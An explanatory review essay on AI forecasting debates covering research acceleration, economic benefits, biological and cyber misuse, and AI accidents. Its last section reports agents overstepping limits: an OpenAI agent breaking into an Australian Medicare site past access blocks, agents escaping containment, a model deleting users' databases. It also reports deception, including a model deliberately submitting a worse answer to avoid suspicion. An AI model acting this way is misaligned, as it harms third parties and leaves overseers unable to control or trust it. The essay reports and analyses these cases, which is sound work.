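Current methods could clearly be taken much further than most experts believed in 2025, at least on problems whose answers somebody can check. Reliability is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of the difficult tasks in writing code to run finished models. Models also lack the ability to learn on the job, and even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, maintains that this limits what they can do at work (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

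### How much AI speeds up AI research

In the 1960s the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at building machines, so its successors would soon far exceed human intelligence. People now call this recursive self-improvement. When Toner spoke, the evidence for it was modest. Google had used its Gemini models to speed up the training of a Gemini model by 1 percent. In informal conversations, junior researchers estimated that AI made them 10 to 150 percent more productive, while senior researchers estimated 2 to 30 percent. Toner expected several things to slow the process: people had to check the AI's work for errors, AI might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, and some experiments take time in the real world.

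The evidence is now much better, though it comes mostly from one company. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

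The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

If AI progress ran at a constant twice its old pace, ten years of progress would take five. If each generation of AI instead halved the time needed to build the next, the speedup would compound. If the first generation took a year, the second would take six months and the third three, and the total would never reach two years however many generations followed. A shortage of computing power or data would stop this process at some point, but people disagree about how much progress would come first.

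Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic study, finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that naively extrapolating the compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks such extrapolations skip several steps, because AI can take over tasks without automating the whole process, and automating a process does not guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he observes that they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Individual scientists have also become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone takes ideas from the same few models.

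METR's finding partly answers Narayanan, because METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how much code people wrote. But it does not show compounding, which would require the speed-up itself to keep growing, from twofold to threefold or fourfold, without a matching increase in computing power. People also remain in charge of some of the hardest parts of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

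### Whether AI stays a tool

Toner considers it reasonable to think of AI as something like a spreadsheet, which has no aims and does nothing when no one is using it. Nearly all the AI systems of 2025 worked that way. If that stays true, the dangers lie in what people do with AI and in how it malfunctions.

Toner gave three reasons to doubt that it will. Developers grow a model by letting a program adjust billions of numbers, and they do not understand its parts the way an engineer understands a phone's. Some models had begun to detect tests and behave differently during them. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long, complicated jobs with little review. Toner suggested a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy, which can keep running by itself and push towards some result without having a mind.

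Toner's commercial prediction has largely come true, as the spread of AI agents shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical colleagues promised to worry once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize Problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he considers those conditions met and complains that people keep inventing new ones.

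Narayanan still thinks people can stay in control without watching every task, provided they step in at enough points. The exception is fully automated self-improvement, where those points might disappear. The dispute over tools therefore depends partly on the dispute over AI research. An agent that works alone for hours already differs from a tool like a spreadsheet, whether or not it has goals of its own.

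### The case for rapid change

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, briefly made the case for fast progress in a discussion published in November 2026 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He thinks companies are close to automating AI research completely, and that they are slightly more likely than not to do so in 2027. Progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and automated researchers would quickly fix the weaknesses of present systems, such as their need for enormous amounts of data. The result would be AI that learns fast from any kind of experience and outperforms the best human experts.

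The first step needs the most support. Patel (2026) tries to supply it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, arguing that AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so a proof without a new idea may disappoint them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better, and machines can find that out by persistently trying known ideas in new combinations. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its central ingredient was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

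A computer can check a proof quickly and with little computing power, but testing a new training method may take a great deal of both time and computing power, which weakens the comparison between the fields. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million tireless researchers would have to wait for the same machines.

Kokotajlo's record on speed is good, though. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, and many readers thought it far too aggressive. Todd cites the project's own review, which found that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

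### The case for slow spread through the economy

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean it will be unimportant. They use the term to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

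Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's transformation of society more than any shortage of capability does. Their main reason is that an invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to train staff, settle who is liable for errors and connect the system to its records.

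So far the economy has behaved as they expected. Todd underestimated AI on several measures of capability but correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on economic output and employment. But this is weak evidence against Kokotajlo, because in the fast case, too, the economy could look ordinary until AI automates its own research.

The philosopher Dan Williams separates the fast view into the claims that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards (Williams (2026), *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, and most of Kapoor and Narayanan's arguments about organisations challenge the third. But they accept that the first could change their minds. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work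 on?*, defends their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. Both sides would therefore learn a lot, though different things, from seeing whether AI research takes off.

### What forecasters expect

The largest recent forecast comes from the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute published on 2 June. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date for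 that agreement is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

Multiplying the two medians gives a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. It is easy to misreport an even chance by 2050 if one overlooks the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

The panel's views have also changed less than the news might suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also forecast AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer on a ten-level scale, where 8 corresponds to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

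Individual forecasters have been bolder. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel announced a change of mind, due in large part to the progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Patel their odds of an intelligence explosion, meaning a burst of self-improvement that produces AI better than any human expert.

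| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | LEAP experts (median) | 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100; if it comes, a median date of 2050 |
| April–May | LEAP superforecasters (median) | 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100; if it comes, a median date of 2047 |
| 13 November | Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| 27 November | Erdil | 10 to 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; median date of 2040 for full automation |
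| 27 November | Kokotajlo | More than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

The panel's forecasts may differ from the individuals' partly because the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. The forecasts also concern different events. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and fairly cheap, while an intelligence explosion could happen inside one company.

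The panel's underestimate of AI progress on a set of hard programming problems is a reason to discount its later dates. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 33 percent on those problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But forecasters who underestimate test scores may still be right about how long AI will take to match people cheaply in every office job.

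Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo to one question, which is whether AI with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data could improve its own software fast enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it could, but both think even his lower odds are high enough that the world needs a plan. Their forecasts for 2027 should help show whose view is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

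### How large the benefits will be, and how soon they will come

People who argue that AI's benefits justify going ahead often don't separate three claims that rest on different evidence: that the benefits will be large, that they will arrive soon, and that delay leads to deaths or missed opportunities.

Economists mostly expect AI to bring benefits that are large by ordinary standards but modest by the standards of AI companies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the United States economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. If AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expect growth of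 around 4 percent. They also expect the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing about half the drop, or some 10 million jobs.

The same study found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Proof that AGI will arrive in 2030 would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

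A simple calculation shows why estimates of AI's economic gains differ. Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 20 percent of the economy, cuts their cost by a quarter, and is adopted by half of all firms. The total gain is about 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, which is a quarter of a percentage point a year over a decade. Doubling both the share of tasks and the rate of adoption quadruples the gain. Kose and Stamm (2026), in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, attribute much of the wide spread in published estimates to assumptions like these. In the long run, they add, it matters even more whether AI boosts productivity once or keeps it growing. Models in which AI also automates invention can produce unprecedented growth.

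Health might improve more than income. LEAP's median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The panel does not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeds 6.1 in any scenario.

The best evidence that the benefits will come soon is from mathematics. OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours, and AI has since solved hundreds of other open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. This is a good reply where people need the answer itself, but it is less convincing in mathematics, where much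 of the value lies in what people come to understand. At a meeting at OpenAI, the mathematician Daniel Litt imagined how progress in mathematics could stall even after machines become far better at it than people, though he did not predict this (Litt 2026, *The End of Mathematics*).

Experimental science is limited by more than a shortage of ideas, so if AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck may move to later ones, such as testing and checking. Even a finished treatment may be slow to help. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many LEAP forecasters doubted whether AI-discovered drugs would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Several others thought AI could reduce the poverty itself.

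### What delay costs

If the benefits are large and would follow quickly from better AI, slowing AI down would harm people. LEAP's forecasts imply about 1.1 million fewer deaths from the three diseases in 2050 after rapid progress than after slow progress. The panel compared these two scenarios and did not consider a pause, but the figure gives some idea of how many lives might be lost if progress were delayed by a year.

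This point is strongest as an argument against a permanent ban on advanced AI. A ban would give up the cures and wealth that advanced AI could bring, and the world would still face other catastrophic risks. In the slow-progress scenario, LEAP's median expert attributes only about 30 percent of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI, and advanced AI might help prevent some other catastrophes, such as natural pandemics. Someone who believes that AI carries a moderate risk, perhaps 5 percent, and a good chance of ending most disease and poverty could therefore reasonably prefer that risk to a world that stays as it is forever.

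Supporters of a pause can accept all of this, because a pause is temporary. Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the proposal as a halt to improving the most advanced AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready. This plan would delay the benefits, so judging it means weighing what is lost by waiting against how much safer the result would be.

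The world has about 8 billion people, so if a year's delay results in 1.1 million more deaths, it still saves lives on balance when it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.014 percentage points. On the most optimistic view, AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 points, more than fifty times as much. Both figures count only people alive today, and including future generations would make the required reduction smaller. Even the larger reduction should be easy to achieve on Christiano's estimate, provided the extra time really does make AI safer, but it is impossible if the total risk is well below 1 percent.

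The reply has two weaknesses. First, even a temporary delay would be too long for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would otherwise have cured in time. Second, the pause might never end. Christiano would end it once security and alignment are ready, but somebody has to decide when they are, and people who put the risk at 50 percent will probably ask for more proof than people who put it at 1 percent.

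## Whether people will use AI to cause serious harm

AI that helps doctors understand a virus may also help somebody who wants to spread one. The marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. An alarming answer from a chatbot adds almost no marginal risk if anyone could find the same information in a library.

People who expect AI to make serious misuse much more common usually believe four things:

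1. AI gives attackers help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. This help is what attackers lack. If they mainly lack a motive, money, materials or practice, better advice changes little.
3. Defenders gain less from AI than attackers do.
4. Safeguards fail often enough to matter. These include filters that block dangerous requests and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Two people can agree that a chatbot explains laboratory work far better than a search engine does and still disagree about the danger. One thinks that almost nobody wants to start an epidemic, so the explanations will mostly go to students. The other thinks that a few people do want to and have been stopped only by a lack of knowledge. A study of past attackers and why they failed might settle this disagreement, but another test of chatbots would not. A third person could share the second person's fears about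 attackers and still be calm, because they expect vaccines and disease surveillance to improve faster than biological weapons.

The second claim came up in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Bridget Williams reports that many forecasters saw little strategic value in biological weapons, which are costly to develop and hard to aim. Some replied that a group trying to kill everyone would not care about aim. The argument is different for governments, which already have laboratories and experts.

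### What novices could do with AI's help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the first claim in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and asked them to work alone through five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

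Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the difference is too small to tell whether AI helped or hindered.

A null result like this can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not originally planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through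 the procedures before they failed. So the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, but a very large effect is unlikely.

The same generation of models helped far more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

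One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practice, which written advice cannot supply. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another explanation is that the advice was bad and novices could not tell. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, studied the participants' conversations with the models. The models used in the trial often gave incorrect advice, but models from 2026 were more accurate.

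How far the null result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. Better models may not change much if the novices lacked practice, but the result is already out of date if they failed because of wrong advice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is a weak protection in either case, because the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Still, novices with correct advice may fail to finish an experiment, and the best way to find out is to repeat the trial with current models.

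A real attack could also be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could spot more of the bad advice. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026).

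### How likely an epidemic is

Estimating risk from laboratory results requires many other assumptions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

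In a separate scenario, AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25 percent, but at only 0.4 percent with certain safeguards. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Sellers of synthetic DNA would screen their customers and orders.

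In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters and specialists about a similar event, before and after telling them the results of the novice trial. The study's definition was a little wider because it also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion.

| Survey | What forecasters assumed or knew | Median chance in 2028 |
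|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | No special assumption | 0.3 percent |
| | AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5 percent |
| | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| | The same, with the safeguards | 0.4 percent |
| Parry and colleagues (all forecasters) | Before the novice trial's results | 0.3 percent |
| | After the results | 0.2 percent |
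| | A later trial finds that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed | 0.7 percent |

The first survey's condition about virologists had come true by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Yet the starting forecast in the second survey was 0.3 percent, the same as in the first, and not close to the 1.5 percent that participants in the first had predicted if the condition were met. Different people answered the two surveys, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. The unchanged forecast is still a reason to doubt that a test result will alarm people as much as they predict.

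The second survey also provides evidence on whether a lack of help is what holds attackers back. Forecasters expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to little more than double the risk of an outbreak, so they evidently thought that other obstacles would remain. Most overestimated how many people in the trial's AI group would succeed. The median forecaster expected 27 percent to succeed, and the median virologist expected 40 percent. After learning the actual result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. These forecasts cover accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate releases, so they overstate the risk from misuse alone.

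The low figure with safeguards depends on companies and governments adopting them and making them work. Quite a few scientists think present measures are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. But about 90 percent of participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models in 2025, despite the models' safeguards.

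### Finding flaws in software and exploiting them

In cybersecurity, the argument is more about whether attackers or defenders gain more, because both use many of the same skills. Both look for flaws in software, but a defender repairs a flaw, while an attacker writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to crash a program or take control of it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

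Outside reviewers agreed about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index, which places the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

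The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The software curl was a good test because it is heavily checked and other AI tools had already examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives a more favourable assessment, describing a significant advance in finding flaws as well.

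If AI helps most with exploiting software flaws, attackers may benefit more at first. A flaw remains dangerous until people install the repair, and faster attackers leave them less time to do so. Epoch AI expects that if these abilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Defenders can also use working exploits to confirm that a suspected flaw is real and worth fixing.

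The evidence about Mythos Preview is only part of the evidence about cybercrime, because much cybercrime depends on fooling people. Better software will not stop somebody from sending money to a convincing impostor. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents thought that AI-assisted deception, including fake videos and personalised messages, would be a main cause.

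### Whether specialists and superforecasters disagree about misuse

The institute's chief executive has said that superforecasters and specialists are relatively close on the risks from AI in biology and cybersecurity. If that is true, the two groups should disagree less about misuse than about rogue systems.

The forecasts of epidemics mostly support the statement. In the 2025 study, the top generalist forecasters made forecasts similar to the experts'. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models epidemics caused by lone attackers. In its model, the yearly risk would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and the two groups' median estimates were similar.

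There is less evidence on cybersecurity, because the institute had not yet published its own research on it when its chief executive made the statement. Its 2026 survey provides a rough comparison. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, so the question covers both misuse and accidents.

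The two groups were further apart in the 2022 tournament, where the questions covered engineered pathogens in general. The median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 0.8 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among specialists. For human extinction, the medians were 0.01 percent and 1 percent. These figures are not very reliable, because only seven specialists completed the final survey and the organisers had recruited some experts for their work on existential risk.

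Specialists and superforecasters agreed much more closely about particular routes to disaster than about the overall risk. For example, specialists expected 0.5 laboratory escapes with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and superforecasters expected 0.68. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of each route. Some specialists may also have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. If so, part of the apparent disagreement about biology is about rogue systems.

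In the same tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of nearly six for an AI catastrophe of the same size, and nearly four for one caused by engineered pathogens. For extinction, they differed by a factor of about eight for AI but a hundred for pathogens. Neither question separates misuse from other causes. Misuse seems to divide the groups less when the question is about an epidemic or a large cyberattack, but the tournament's results don't support saying the same about extinction.

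A small gap between two medians can also hide large differences between individuals. Before Parry and colleagues revealed the results of the novice trial, the middle half of their forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at between 0.005 and 1 percent. That range narrowed a lot once the forecasters had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Some may have learned something, and others may simply have moved towards the group.

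### Whether to publish model weights

Two people who accept the same facts about misuse can want different policies on openly released weights, even if neither worries about states. Suppose both agree that nobody can recall a published model, and both accept the forecast that a set of safeguards, including private weights, would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic in the influenza scenario from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. An epidemic in this forecast kills more than 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

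One of them wants to ban the release of weights for the most capable models, because a mistake would be permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and stop it, as Anthropic did in the five biology cases. Nobody could have done that if the scientists had been running the model on their own computers.

The other would let developers publish their weights and would focus on the sellers of synthetic DNA. Screening can catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, and researchers who need open models can still use them. We can't use the 0.4 percent forecast to choose between these policies, because it assumes all the safeguards are in place together. An estimate of how much keeping weights private would further reduce the risk once DNA screening is in place would be more useful to both people.

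They may also measure marginal risk from different starting points. If a similar model is already available to download, publishing another one adds little risk, which is a good argument for allowing any single release. But each release becomes the starting point for judging the next, so a series of releases that each seem harmless can add up to a large increase in what attackers can do. People who judge releases one at a time will therefore tend to permit some that people who judge the whole series might oppose.

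The balance also differs between biology and cybersecurity. Many defenders can search software for flaws at the same time, and the security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Closing the weights would take a useful tool away from people who cannot afford the best private models. For cybersecurity, a reasonable compromise is to give defenders early access, as Project Glasswing did, and to publish the weights after they have fixed the flaws. This works less well in biology, because nobody can protect a whole population as quickly as developers can patch software. People who worry mainly about hackers may therefore support a delayed publication that people who worry mainly about epidemics oppose. A general-purpose model may have both kinds of ability, so unless its developer can reliably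 remove the biological knowledge before publication, one decision has to cover both.

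## Whether AI will fail by accident or act against its overseers

AI can also do harm that nobody asked for. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its own agents had misbehaved, including some in which they broke into other organisations' computers. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

People describe such events very differently. The Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* introduces experts' comments on an agent that "went rogue" during a test, got onto the open web and hacked a startup. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, treats breaches at the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal as a malfunction or containment failure. In the sceptical newsletter *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product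 choices*, Sam (2026) observes that some people blame careless security and testing, while others think the companies are about to lose control of their models.

### One incident, two readings

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read some of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the agent also got past repeated access blocks. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'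 records or passwords, deleted anything or arranged a way back in.

Someone who considers this an ordinary failure will point out that the agent was looking for data on medical spending, as OpenAI wanted, in a place likely to have some. OpenAI had not set firm enough limits on what the agent could do, and the server had a security hole. The remedies are familiar, such as restricting the agent's internet access and patching the server.

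Someone who considers the agent's behavior an early sign of a rogue system will point to the blocks. A block is a fairly clear signal that a website's owner doesn't want visitors to go further, and the agent worked around it. An agent that works around a stranger's refusal might also work around its developer's order to stop. It wouldn't need a sinister goal to do so, because Bengio's argument before the Munk debate applies to almost any goal, including research on medical spending.

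The breach doesn't meet the full definition of a rogue system, which also has to resist correction. OpenAI found the breach only in a later review, so nobody had tried to stop the agent while it was working. DeepMind's safety plan would probably call the case misalignment, but that category is broad enough to include a biased loan program, so the label doesn't decide between the two readings. Other evidence could:

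| Evidence | Suggests an ordinary failure | Suggests an early sign of a rogue system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning | It took the files for public ones. | It recognised that the files were off limits and looked for a way in. |
| What it did with its access | It read what might help with the task and left. | It took passwords, kept a way back in or copied itself. |
| What it told its user | It explained where the data came from. | It hid the source. |
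| Repeats of the task with a clear order to use only public pages | It obeys. | It breaks in anyway, or does so only when it seems that nobody is watching. |

OpenAI's findings about what the agent did with its access favour the ordinary reading. The test file is ambiguous, because an honest tester and an intruder would both create one to check that a security hole works. Repeating the task would be most informative, since one run can't show whether the agent misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

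Some other incidents are harder to explain as misunderstandings. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Both appear in 25 of the cases. This shows that some agents hide what they have done, but not how often agents deceive people in ordinary use, because the compilers were looking for misbehaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's documentation. A model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

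### Whether ordinary precautions will cope with accidents

Many harms from AI involve no sign of rebellion. In 2025, Australian academics found invented references in a $439,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for a government department. According to the AI Incident Database, Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers reports of a more damaging failure. Several developers said an OpenAI model had deleted their files and entire databases without permission.

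Biased decisions are harder to notice, because each one may look reasonable. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and hospitals used this as a measure of how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 18 percent of those selected, and correcting the error would have raised this to 47 percent. The researchers found the bias by comparing thousands of records, since a doctor could not have detected it from one patient's score. They then worked with the program's maker on a version with 84 percent less bias.

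Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to handle AI accidents much as they handled accidents with earlier technologies. Testing finds some faults before release, and liability gives companies a reason to prevent others. Gradual deployment keeps the stakes low until a system has proved reliable. In *AI as Normal Technology* they point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, have left the business while the more careful Waymo has grown. The hospital program also fits their view, because outsiders found the fault and the maker could reduce it.

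People who think AI is different usually mention its speed, its scale and how little anyone understands its inner workings. Speed is the weakest of these reasons, because engineers have long used automatic protection for machines that fail faster than people can react. An agent can delete a database before anybody has read its plan, but restricted permissions can block the deletion just as quickly, and backups can restore the data.

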